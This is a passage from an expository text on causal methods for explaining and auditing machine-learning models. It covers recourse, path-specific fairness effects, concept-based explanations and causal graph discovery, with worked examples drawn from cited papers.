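The second part fails if, for instance, students are more stressed at resits or do better because they have seen the exam before. If both parts hold and there are no hidden common causes, the distribution of each downstream feature given its direct causes is the same after the action as in the original records.

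One unknown remains, which is how closely a person's position after the action matches their position before it. Plečko and colleagues measure position by rank. For savings, this is the share of people with the same income who have less saved. A number τ describes how strongly the two ranks are related: at 1 they are identical, and at 0 they are independent. The first of three algorithms simulates the action for one person:

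1. Find the person's current rank for a downstream feature.
2. Draw a new rank, which will tend to be close to the old one if τ is high.
3. Find the value at that rank among people whose direct causes have the new values.
4. Do the same for every other downstream feature, then run the model.

Repeating this many times gives the person's chance of approval. Unpaired records can't determine τ, so the analyst tries several values and checks how much the answer changes.

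The second algorithm estimates τ from paired records and tests whether the assumed relationship between ranks fits them. The third doesn't need the stability assumption, but it needs many more paired records. It predicts each feature's value after the action from the feature's earlier value and the values of its causes before and after the action. Plečko and colleagues prove that for linear equations with normally distributed inputs and enough data, using the earlier information multiplies the unavoidable error variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured inputs before and after the action. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls by 64%.

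The first algorithm was applied to records of 10,459 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. The simulated action raised the share of accounts with no late payments to 85% and cut the share of the credit limit in use to 20%. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the predicted scores spread out more, so the chance of approval depended on τ, which couldn't be determined from the records.

The other two algorithms need paired records, which Plečko and colleagues simulated from equations fitted to the same data. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 paired ones, the test usually rejected the assumed relationship between ranks when it was wrong, and rarely did so when it was right. When stability failed, the third algorithm came closer to the true results than the second algorithm's model. These experiments show that the methods work when the graph is correct, but they don't show that real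 applicants' circumstances change as the simulations assume.

### Hidden causes and paired records

Plečko and colleagues assume no hidden common causes. If family background is a hidden cause of both income and savings, the first algorithm gives the wrong answer for the refused applicant, whatever the value of τ. It draws the applicant's new savings from those of today's high earners, but a better job wouldn't change the applicant's family background. Plečko and colleagues note that hidden causes may make their test reject the assumed relationship between ranks. But a rejection could also mean that stability fails or that the relationship has a different form, so the lender can't tell from it what is wrong.

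A lender could still use paired records, which describe the same people before and after a change, to estimate a refused applicant's chance of approval after getting a better-paid job. Suppose the lender randomly chose some low earners who, like the applicant, had no savings, and helped them into better-paid jobs. The share later approved would estimate that chance directly, whatever the hidden causes were.

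If applicants choose whether to follow the advice, hidden causes can again affect both that choice and its outcome. Conscientious people may be more likely both to find a better job and to save what they earn, so the success rate among those who followed the advice would overestimate everyone else's chance of success if they followed it. Plečko and colleagues can correct for such choices when they depend only on recorded features, but leave choices that also depend on unrecorded features to future work.

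### When the lender updates its model

Advice can also fail because many people follow it and the lender then retrains its model on their data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice can fail in this way even when it improves people's real qualifications.

In one example, an employer rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor much activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All of these applicants have low autonomy, an unmeasured trait that affects whether they are qualified. Getting a degree makes only 18% of them qualified, compared with 55% of people who already had degrees. Once these new degree holders make up 20% of the training data, the updated model rejects everyone with a degree.

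This happens because autonomy stays the same between attempts. If the unmeasured inputs were redrawn for each attempt, advice that changed only causes of the outcome would remain valid. Advice to change effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, can fail whether or not those inputs are redrawn. In a simulation based on college admissions data, such advice cut the acceptance rate of people who followed it by nearly 80% after retraining.

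König and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes, but such a cause could produce a similar failure. Suppose savings predict repayment only because conscientious people both save more and repay more reliably. Applicants who saved because the lender told them to would be no more likely to repay than before. Savings would then predict repayment less well, and a retrained model could refuse the same applicants again.

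## Can a feature's influence be divided among causal pathways?

Recourse concerns things a person could change, while discrimination law concerns things they can't change or shouldn't have to, such as race or religion. Suppose members of a minority religion get lower average scores from the lender than other applicants. The model might use religion itself. Or it might use income, which could be lower for members because employers pay them less or because more of them grew up in poor regions, where everyone earns less. A single attribution for religion doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

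### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Take some invented equations, with income in thousands of pounds:

- income = 30 − 3 × member − 10 × poor region, plus individual variation that averages 0
- score = 2 × income − 5 × member

Of the members, 60% grew up in a poor region, compared with 20% of other applicants. The average scores are 37 and 56, a gap of 19 points. Two hypothetical averages divide it:

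| Applicants | Religion entered in the model | Income | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | Non-member | Their own | 56 |
| Members | Non-member | What they would earn as non-members | 48 |
| Members | Non-member | Their own | 42 |
| Members | Member | Their own | 37 |

The drop from 56 to 48 is the spurious effect, which comes from shared background. The drop from 48 to 42 is the indirect effect through income, and the drop from 42 to 37 is the direct effect. The third row is a nested counterfactual, because the model's input lists the applicant as a non-member but with the income of a member.

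In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) define the three effects by comparisons of this kind and prove that they account for the whole gap, whatever the equations are. If religion and income interacted in the score, the size of each effect could depend on the order of the steps.

Only the 48 requires causal inference. If the lender records region and there are no other hidden common causes, it can calculate this number by weighting non-members' average scores in each kind of region (40 and 60) by the share of members who grew up there: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48.

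Religion and income form a bow graph if the lender doesn't record region. The lender then can't tell how much of the remaining 14 points comes from lower pay for members and how much from region. It can still measure the direct effect by changing the religion field in members' records and rerunning the model.

In one simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, a company hires people solely for their education, but education makes people less religious, so the company hires fewer believers. Measures that follow only causal paths from religion to hiring were about zero, and the spurious effect accounted for the whole gap. In another simulation, with hidden common causes, the hiring gap was only 0.009 because direct and indirect effects of about 0.8 each cancelled each other out. Equal hiring rates are therefore not evidence that a company ignores religion. The second analysis used data from a simulated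 randomised experiment, which researchers could not run in practice because they cannot assign people a religion at random.

### A variable that needs two values at once

Now suppose religion also affects whether people get a degree, and a degree affects the score both directly, as a model input, and by raising income. A court wants to know how much of religion's effect on the score goes through degrees and then income, excluding the direct effect of the degree input.

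To answer, the lender would have to calculate each person's income from the education they would have as a member, but fill in the degree field as if they were a non-member. A variable that has to take two values like this is called a recanting witness. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, explains that it has this name because it "changes the story" between one path and another.

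Two models show why this blocks identification. In both, half the people in each religious group have degrees, everyone with a degree has a high income and nobody else does, and the score is 1 for people with a degree and a high income and 0 for everyone else.

- Model 1: religion doesn't affect anyone's education.
- Model 2: people who would get a degree as non-members would not get one as members, and the reverse.

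The two models produce the same records and the same results in any experiment. If everyone were a non-member, the average score would be 0.5. A second scenario keeps everyone's degree field as it would be for a non-member but gives them the income they would have if their education were that of a member. The average stays at 0.5 in model 1 but falls to 0 in model 2, where nobody has both a degree in the field and a high income.

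No hidden common cause is involved, and the lender knows the scoring formula exactly. It would help if the score were the sum of one part that depends on the degree and another that depends on income, because the lender could then average each part separately without knowing which degree and income values occur together in the same person.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers the four paths in such a graph: the direct path, the path through the other mediator alone (here income), and two paths through the witness (here education). Only the effects along the last two cannot be identified separately, but their sum can be. The lender could therefore report religion's total effect through education.

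The lender could instead change the question and calculate income from an education drawn at random from the distribution for members, which would give an average of 0.25 in both models. That number is identifiable, but it no longer describes what would happen to the same person along two paths. The recanting-twin effects in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* are substitutes of this type. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a different definition that also gives identifiable effects, even when there is a recanting witness.

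### Hidden causes that link two pathways

A hidden common cause can create the same problem even when no single variable has to take two values. Suppose religion and family background, which is hidden, each affect both a person's degree and their income, but the degree doesn't affect income. To isolate religion's effect through income, the lender needs to know how the incomes people would have as members are paired with the degrees the same people would have as non-members.

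Suppose half of the religion's members and half of non-members come from well-off families, and the rest come from poorer ones. In one model, people from well-off families get both a degree and a high income, and everyone else gets neither. In the other, the same holds for non-members, but among members, people from poorer families get both and everyone else gets neither. Half of each religious group has both in either model, so the lender can't tell the models apart. But in the second model, nobody would have a degree if they were a non-member and also a high income if they were a member.

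Shpitser calls a confounded component a district, and gives a test for any set of chosen paths:

1. Remove the protected attribute, and keep only the variables that still affect the outcome.
2. Group these variables into confounded components.
3. Look for a component that the attribute enters both by a chosen path and by one that wasn't chosen. This is a recanting district.

A recanting witness is a recanting district with one variable. If there is a recanting district, even unlimited experiments can't determine the effect along the chosen pathways. Otherwise, that effect is identifiable from observational data exactly when the attribute's total effect is. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) stresses that an analyst has to check both conditions when there are hidden variables.

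When both conditions hold, the analyst starts from the formula for the total effect, which has one factor for each confounded component. The analyst then sets the attribute to its new value in the factors that the chosen paths enter and to its old value in the others.

Hidden common causes don't always create a recanting district. Shpitser's example follows HIV patients over two months of drug treatment. The drugs cause side effects and affect adherence (whether patients keep taking the drugs) and survival, and general health is a hidden cause of side effects and survival. The effect through adherence, excluding paths through side effects, is identifiable because adherence in each month has its own component. If general health also affected adherence in the second month, adherence and side effects would be in the same component, and the effect would not be identifiable.

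For real outcomes such as survival, the formula also assumes that certain facts about a person in one hypothetical situation are independent of facts about them in another. Shpitser points out that nobody can test this. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead relates path effects to interventions on an expanded graph, in which the cause has parts that someone could set independently. The religion field on a loan application is such a part, since an auditor can change it without changing what employers know.

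Two recent papers use proxies for hidden variables. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) allows hidden common causes in general, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) covers an unrecorded witness. Both estimate the effect along the path that goes around the witness, so the witness needs only one value, but neither separates the effects along the two paths through it.

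### Bounds on unfairness in a risk score

When the effects aren't identifiable, an auditor can try to bound them. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this for COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The paper reduces every variable to two values and counts scores above 5 out of 10 as high.

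Their method uses a search algorithm and background knowledge to choose a graph, which may contain hidden common causes. It then samples thousands of causal models that fit the data and calculates the effects in each. Each hidden variable needs only a limited number of states to represent every possibility. For example, it needs 17 when its component and that component's direct causes total four yes-or-no variables.

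The table gives the ranges that contain 95% of the sampled values. The signs follow the same convention as in the lender's example, so the three effects add up to the gap in the chance of a high score.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants and others | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Defendants over 30 and under 30 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
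| Men and women | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

The narrow range for race follows almost entirely from the chosen graph, although it looks like the strongest result. The graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the spurious effect must equal the observed gap, and the width of the range reflects only the estimation. Rho and colleagues mention that racial bias among judges could affect a defendant's criminal record. If the graph had an arrow from race to prior convictions, some of the gap could be an indirect effect.

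The results for age better illustrate what we can learn from data despite hidden causes. They suggest that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score by 3 to 45 percentage points. This 95% range depends on how the method samples models, and some models outside it may also fit the data.

Whether COMPAS counts as fair also depends on the definition of fairness. Under a well-known definition by Kusner and colleagues, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it would stay the same had the person's protected attribute been different. COMPAS passes this test for race in the chosen graph, despite the 25-point gap. But Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's score can still be unfair.

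### Dividing the credit for one prediction

The methods above compare groups, while several attribution methods try to divide the credit for predictions among pathways or sources. In the earlier example, the applicant's income and savings are both 2, and their score equals their savings. The lender's records fit both a world with family gifts, where an extra unit of income adds 1 to savings, and a world without them, where it adds 1.5.

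Heskes and colleagues split each causal Shapley value into two parts. As each feature is added, the direct part is the change in the average prediction from entering its value in the model while the distribution of the other free features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. For this applicant, income's credit is entirely indirect and savings' is entirely direct. Savings' credit was 1 with gifts and 0.5 without, so the direct part may be unidentifiable even when the formula is known. The definition allows hidden common causes anywhere, but the published procedure allows them only within a group of features.

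Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, assign credit to arrows instead of features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the value that a feature passes along one arrow without changing what it passes along its other arrows. It averages over orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it, then gives each feature the credit of its outgoing arrows. The fixed values are the applicant's recorded values, so no feature needs a value from a second hypothetical world.

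In an example from Sun and colleagues, X₂ equals X₁ plus noise between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For the input (1, 2) and a baseline of 0, intervening on features assigns a credit of 0.75 to X₁ and 1.25 to X₂. Intervening on arrows assigns 1.5 to X₁ and 0.5 to X₂, because X₁ gets the credit for its contribution to X₂. Sun and colleagues consider the first result misleading, but an analyst could reasonably want to know how much the current value of X₂ matters, wherever it came from.

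DAG-SHAP assumes there are no hidden common causes. For the lender's applicant, it would in both worlds give the same credits as asymmetric Shapley values, 3 to income and −1 to savings. In the world with family gifts, the arrow from income to savings should get only 2.

*PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues, 2023) introduced path-wise SHAP, which explains the effect of one yes-or-no feature, such as sex in a model of college admissions. To measure the effect of sex through a student's choice of department, the method calculates the difference that sex makes when all other features are known, then subtracts the difference that sex makes when the department is unknown. The results don't add up to the prediction.

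The calculation uses conditional averages, so it can be done whether or not there are hidden common causes, but its causal interpretation requires that none confound the feature's effect. In the religion example, membership lowers the score by 5 when income is known and by 19 when it is unknown. The calculation therefore assigns −5 − (−19) = 14 points to the path through income, which combines the indirect effect of 6 with the spurious effect of 8. If region were among the features, the same calculation would give 6.

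*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) separates what a variable adds from what it inherits. If a late train delays a second train, which delays a third, the second train's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it adds itself. The method rewrites the target as a function of every variable's unmeasured input, or noise term. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the target's uncertainty, such as its variance, among these terms. If the target is a score given to applicants, this explains why scores vary across applicants but not why one applicant got a particular score.

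The noise terms must be independent, which rules out hidden common causes. Without family gifts, income's noise contributes 4.5 of the score's variance of 6, and savings' noise contributes 1.5. With gifts, the parts specific to income and savings contribute 1 each, and family background, which belongs to neither feature, contributes the other 4, or two thirds of the variance.

The analyst also has to recover the noise terms, which the graph and data alone don't determine. Janzing and colleagues give an example with a cause X and an effect Y, both yes-or-no. In one model, a fair coin decides whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. In the other, the coin alone determines Y. Both models produce the same data, but X contributes half a bit of information in the first and nothing in the second. If each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the analyst can recover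 the noise by subtraction, as in the first recourse method. With family gifts, the same subtraction would still produce a number for every applicant, but it would attribute part of family background's influence to income.

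## What if the explanation is given in concepts the model does not take as input?

An image classifier takes pixels as input, but a birdwatcher who asks why it labelled a photo "duck" expects an answer about the beak or the feathers. Beaks are not an input, so even someone who knows the classifier's exact formula may not know how a different beak would change its output.

Ducks have broad beaks, and people usually photograph them on water. The species affects both the beak and the background, these affect the pixels, and the pixels determine the prediction. If an analyst records only the beak and the prediction, latent projection gives the bow graph, with an arrow from beak to prediction and a bidirected edge between them. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, call this induced unmeasured confounding. The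 pixels and the prediction share no hidden cause, so the confounding arises only when the explanation uses variables other than the pixels.

Two classifiers could produce the same records:

- Classifier A outputs "duck" whenever the photo shows water.
- Classifier B outputs "duck" for broad beaks and "not a duck" for other beaks, but gets this the wrong way round in bad light, which affects 20% of photos whatever they show.

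Models A and B both output "duck" for 80% of broad-beaked birds and 20% of narrow-beaked ones. Changing every beak from narrow to broad would not affect A's output, but it would raise B's share of "duck" labels from 20% to 80%. If half the photos show broad beaks, the simple bounds for a bow graph with binary variables only limit the effect to between −20 and 80 percentage points.

The analyst could also record whether each photo shows water. Among photos with water, A always outputs "duck", while B still outputs "duck" for 80% of photos with broad beaks and 20% of the others. This is back-door adjustment, so it can fail if the beak and the prediction have another common cause that wasn't recorded. The analyst could instead edit the beak in each photo and rerun the classifier. This works whatever the hidden causes are, as long as the edit changes nothing else that the classifier responds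 to.

### Changing one concept at a time

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

The intervention adds or removes the concept and leaves all other concepts unchanged. This isn't always possible. For example, adding night to a street scene removes the daylight.

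They tested the idea on artificial images, which they could produce with and without the concept. In one test, a classifier distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was the colour red. In another, it distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. The table compares the concept's true effect with the plain difference in average output between images that have the concept and images that don't.

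| Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Plain difference | Estimate from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars: 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Bars: 99% of horizontal, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Rooms: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Rooms: 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, but red bars are more often horizontal, so the plain difference is 0.21. TCAV, an established method that looks for concepts in a network's internal representations, gave colour a score of 0.76 out of 1. In the second row, the classifier does use colour. A strong correlation in the training data can therefore change what a model learns and also mislead someone trying to explain it.

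The last column shows a method for cases where researchers can't produce the images they need to order. Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate images from a concept label, a class label and some random numbers. They generated each image twice, changing only the concept label, and compared the classifier's outputs. A variant that started from real images was less reliable and gave 0.30 instead of 0.58 in the second row.

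The generator learns from the same correlated images as the classifier, so it might draw a car whenever someone requests a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and in a test with coloured digits the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a random label should have almost no effect, and it was 0.003. If a generator fails either check, its estimates are probably wrong, but they may still be wrong if it passes both. For photos of real faces, they could only compare their estimates with those from another generator, which might have made similar mistakes.

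### When the concept labels are affected too

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts, which also serve as the explanation. They learn the concepts from human annotations, which can be affected by the rest of the photo. In one photo of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator marked the bird's back as definitely green, apparently because of the colours and reflections around it. The species' average for a green back is only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

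Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, treat the context of a photo as a hidden common cause of the image and the annotation. They assume that

annotation = part that depends on the species + part that depends on the context

If the context has the same distribution for every species, it adds the same amount to every species' average annotation. They therefore replace each annotation with the average for its species, train a network to predict these averages from the image, and predict the species from the network's output.

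The experiment used 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 concepts. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photos, up from 39.5%. The average correlation between the concepts predicted from the image and those predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. The higher correlation is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because the method trains the network to predict those same species averages.

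The assumption about context also fails in the duck example. Ducks appear on water more often than other birds do, so averaging over duck photos keeps the influence of water while removing real differences between ducks, such as an injured beak. The method is better suited to removing variation in lighting and camera angle that is unrelated to the species.

### Finding out which concepts matter

Methods that highlight important pixels avoid hidden common causes, but their explanations can be vague. A highlighted wing doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the wing's shape or its pattern. Sani and colleagues instead record a set of concepts along with the model's predictions, and apply a causal discovery method that allows for hidden causes. For each concept, the result can be that it affects the prediction, that it only shares a hidden cause with the prediction, or that the data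 are not enough to tell.

A test of the method used simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier restricted to using the bars. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles were correlated with the prediction. The test left horizontal bars out of the recorded concepts, which made them a hidden common cause of triangles and the prediction. The method correctly found that triangles had no effect on the prediction.

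The method could rule out triangles as a cause of the prediction because circles also made triangles more likely but had no connection with the bars. If triangles affected the prediction, images with circles would tend to get different predictions from images without them. They didn't, so the correlation between triangles and the prediction had to come from something else. Without the circles, the data might not have settled the question. For vertical bars, which the classifier did use, the method found only a possible effect.

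Sani and colleagues also show how leaving out a concept can distort Shapley attributions. Suppose the prediction includes the product of two correlated concepts, μ · Z₁ · Z₃, and Z₁ is at its average value in a given image. When the analyst records both concepts, this product contributes −½ · μ · Cov(Z₁, Z₃) to Z₁'s attribution. If Z₃ is left out, Z₁'s attribution is zero, although the prediction depends on Z₁.

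They then applied the discovery method to a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. Of seven findings radiologists reported, the method most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and infiltration as possible causes of the prediction. All three are medically plausible, but the study used only 239 X-rays.

The results for a bird classifier were less stable. In the first version of their paper, Sani and colleagues listed wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape among the most consistent possible causes. In a revised version, they used a much stricter threshold for the statistical tests and listed size, eye colour and bill shape instead. Nobody knows the true effects, so we can't tell which list is more accurate. Sani and colleagues suggest that realistic edited images could eventually be used to test this.

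### Designing a model that can answer the question

The causal concept effect keeps every other concept fixed, but smiling also raises a person's cheekbones. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) consider counterfactual questions that include such consequences. For example, if a model rated someone attractive in a photo where they were smiling, would it still have done so if they hadn't smiled?

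A type of model is called causally interpretable for a question if all models of that type that fit the same data give the same answer to it. The data include the concepts, the images and the predictions.

Models that work directly from pixels provably never meet this standard. Suppose a good mood always makes people smile and also shows around their eyes, and that nobody smiles without being in a good mood. Mood is then a hidden common cause of the smile and the rest of the image. A classifier that responds to the smile and one that responds to the eyes would agree on every real photo. But if a happy person had kept a straight face, only the classifier that responds to the smile would have given a different rating.

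Models that use concepts instead of pixels can have a similar problem even without a hidden common cause. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model rates people attractive if they smile or have high cheekbones. Of those who smile, 60% have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of those who don't. The photo shows someone with both. Without the smile, the rating would depend on whether the person's cheekbones would still be high, and two explanations of the data give different answers:

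- If a person's cheekbones with a smile reveal nothing about how they would look without one, the chance is 30%.
- If 60% of people have the right bone structure for high cheekbones, and half of these have them even without smiling, the chance is 50%, because the person in the photo must have that bone structure.

This is the same difficulty as in the training-course example, where the data didn't reveal how one person would respond to a change.

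An analyst can use a model to answer a question about changing certain concepts exactly when every concept the model uses is either one of those being changed or not downstream of them. For the smile question, the model may use smiling and gender, but not cheekbones. The analyst estimates the concepts in the photo, replaces "smiling" with "not smiling", keeps the person's gender, and runs the model. Hidden causes of smiling don't matter, because a concept that isn't downstream of smiling would keep the same value for this person if the smile were changed. The analyst therefore needs to know only what smiling affects, not the whole graph.

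But leaving out concepts can make the model less accurate. Hwang and colleagues showed this with 60,000 images of coloured digits, where the digit affected whether a bar appeared at the top. The most accurate model used the digit, the colour and the bar, but estimates of how its prediction would change with a different digit were far from the true values. When the model did not use the bar, the estimates were correct but the model was less accurate.

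Hwang and colleagues also trained models on photos of celebrities. The model that used only smiling and gender consistently gave higher attractiveness ratings when they changed "not smiling" to "smiling". They note that this agrees with common sense, but nobody knows the true answers for real faces.

The guarantee depends on detecting the concepts accurately. If the smile detector also responds to people's eyes, the system still depends on pixels in ways that the list of concepts doesn't show. The proof about pixel-based models covers only what an analyst can work out from existing data. Someone who can run such a model on new photos can learn more, but still has to work out what a photo would have looked like without the smile.

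### Concepts in text

Researchers can often rewrite a text and run a language model again, which is easier than editing a photo realistically. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures a concept's effect on a model's answers by changing that concept and keeping the others fixed. The paper notes that this can fail if a researcher deletes a patient's race from a medical question, because the model may still infer it from the patient's name. Replacing one race with another is less of a problem, because the model can then use the stated race instead of guessing.

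A researcher can also change the model's internal representation of the text. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) takes this approach to measure how symptoms in clinical notes affect predicted diagnoses. This avoids having to write a convincing note without the symptom, but the researcher has to remove the symptom from the representation without removing anything else.

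Even a successful rewrite can be misleading, because language models may react to any change in wording. Suppose swapping a patient's gender changes 10% of a model's answers, but rephrasing the question without changing its meaning changes 9%. The 10% is then poor evidence that gender matters. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the effects of the two kinds of edit.

Sometimes researchers have only existing texts and people's responses to them. Suppose a company wants to know whether politeness makes complaints more successful. Staff give a letter 1 extra point for being polite and 4 for including detailed evidence, and 70% of polite letters include such evidence, compared with 30% of the others. Polite letters then score 2.6 points more on average, but 1.6 of those points come from the evidence. If the company attributes the whole difference to politeness, its estimate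 has omitted-variable bias. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one attribute as an average over all variations of the rest of the text, and shows that a poor description of the rest can bias the estimate in this way.

If the company tries to fix this by describing the rest of the text in as much detail as possible, perhaps with a language model's representation of it, the description will include words such as "please", which reveal whether the letter is polite. The company would then find no polite and impolite letters with matching descriptions to compare. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) proposes hiding the words that reveal the attribute before computing the representation. This made the estimates more stable and less biased than leaving those words in. The analyst still has to decide which words to hide, because hiding too many could remove evidence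 that the comparison needs to take into account.

### Inside the network

Researchers with full access to a neural network can record and set all of its internal activations, the numbers that its components pass to one another. If they also record the input and any random numbers the network uses, the computation has no hidden common causes. But a complete description of a large network is too complicated to serve as an explanation, so researchers look for simpler descriptions that leave out most components.

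Suppose component A is 0 or 1 depending on the input, component B copies A, and the output is 3A + B. A simplified description includes only B and the output. In ordinary runs, the output is 4 when B is 1 and 0 when B is 0, so B appears to raise the output by 4. But changing B from 0 to 1 while leaving A alone raises the output by only 1. Omitting A makes it a hidden common cause of B and the output, so the simplified description is another bow graph.

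Leaving out A would do no harm if A affected the output only through B. The description could also keep the whole input, which determines A. But each input always comes with the same value of B, so we still couldn't learn from ordinary runs what happens when B changes and the input stays the same.

Researchers can avoid the problem by setting activations in the full network instead of relying on correlations between them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures how a small change to part of a language model's internal state affects the probability of words that express a given concept. In the simple network above, changing B slightly in this way would give the correct rate of 1 point per unit, even if the researcher had never noticed A. However, the effects of small changes may not predict those of large ones when the network's response isn't linear.

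## What if the causal graph itself is uncertain?

The preceding sections took the causal graph as given. In the smoking example, two graphs that fit the same figures gave effects of 0.12 and 0.52, so choosing the wrong graph can cause a larger error than estimating poorly. Data can rule out some graphs but usually leave many, and these often differ in where they place the hidden common causes.

### Testing a graph

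An analyst can test a graph through the edges it leaves out. If the lender draws only lottery → income → savings, where the lottery assigns places on a job-training course, then winners and losers with the same income should have the same distribution of savings. If the records show a difference, the graph is wrong, but the lender could repair it in at least two ways. The course may also teach people to budget, which would add an arrow from the lottery to savings. Or income and savings may share a hidden cause, in which case comparing people with equal incomes opens the path lottery → income ↔ savings.

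If the lender had included income ↔ savings from the start, the graph would have implied no independence, and this test could not have refuted it. The lender's graph of income, savings and repayment connects every pair of variables, so it also implies no independence that the test could check.

In a Markovian graph, one test per variable is enough. It checks whether the variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given its direct causes. This fails when some direct causes are hidden, because an analyst can't condition on unrecorded variables. Jeong and colleagues condition instead on other variables in the same confounded component, and on the recorded direct causes of those variables. One of their graphs, with seven measured variables and two hidden causes, implies 753 independences, but an analyst needs to test only five because the others follow from them. With n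 variables and at most s in any confounded component, the number of tests grows no faster than n · 2^s, which can still be too many if a component is large.

Some of the independences implied by an expert-drawn graph of 11 signalling proteins did not hold when tested on 853 samples. Researchers often treat this graph as the correct answer when comparing methods for learning graphs.

Passing every test would still be only weak support for a graph, because other graphs may imply the same independences. Some graphs also restrict the data in ways that these tests don't cover. For example, the napkin graph implies no independences among grades, degree, income and repayment, but it requires the ratio formula to give the same answer for applicants with and without a degree.

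### Learning a graph with FCI

An analyst who has no graph to test can look for all the graphs that fit. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, does this while allowing for hidden common causes. Suppose the lender also records whether a factory near each applicant has closed. Closures have nothing to do with the lottery, but both affect income. The records show that, among people with the same income, neither is related to savings. FCI then works as follows:

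1. Connect every pair of variables, with a circle at both ends of each edge to mark what is still unknown.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent given some set of the others. Only lottery – income, closure – income and income – savings remain.
3. Look for colliders. The lottery and closures are independent until we condition on income, so income is a collider between them, and both edges get an arrowhead at income.
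4. Apply further rules. Conditioning on income makes the lottery and savings independent, so income isn't a collider between those two. The lottery's edge already has an arrowhead at income, so the remaining edge must be income → savings.

The output is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. It shows only what all the graphs with the same independences have in common.

| Edge in the PAG | Meaning |
|---|---|
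| X → Y | X affects Y, perhaps through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither affects the other, and hidden causes connect them |
| X ○→ Y | Y doesn't affect X; X affects Y, or they share a hidden cause, or both |
| X ○–○ Y | Any of these relations is possible, in either direction |

The arrow in the first row does not rule out a hidden common cause. As Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) explain in *FoundCause*, a correct FCI output never puts a bidirected edge between two variables if one affects the other, so it never shows the bow graph as a bidirected edge.

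Sometimes the other variables can rule out a hidden common cause. Lottery winners and losers with equal incomes don't differ in savings, as they would if income and savings shared a hidden cause. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, call an arrow "visible" when no graph in the class has a hidden cause confounding it. If income and savings did share a hidden cause, FCI would keep edges to savings from both the lottery and closures, and leave circles at both ends of the edge between income and savings.

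FCI's full set of rules recovers everything that independences can reveal, provided it has perfect information about them, according to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026). *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this, which include correct test results and faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than coincidence. One of the two original bow models violates faithfulness, because the effect of income on savings exactly cancels the influence of family background. FCI would find no correlation, delete the edge, and report that income and savings are unconnected.

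Exact cancellation is unlikely, but *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) points out that even when faithfulness holds, some dependences can be very close to zero. A test on a few hundred records may miss them, and wrongly deleting one edge can then change the inferred direction of others.

### Effects that every remaining graph agrees on

An analyst can sometimes identify an effect without knowing which graph in the class is correct. In the factory closure example, the distribution of savings under do(income) equals the distribution among people who have that income, whichever of the remaining graphs is true. Jaber and colleagues adapt the three rules of do-calculus to PAGs and provide an algorithm that plays the same role as the ID algorithm. If the algorithm fails, no method can identify the effect from the PAG and the observational distribution. This guarantee assumes that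 the PAG is correct.

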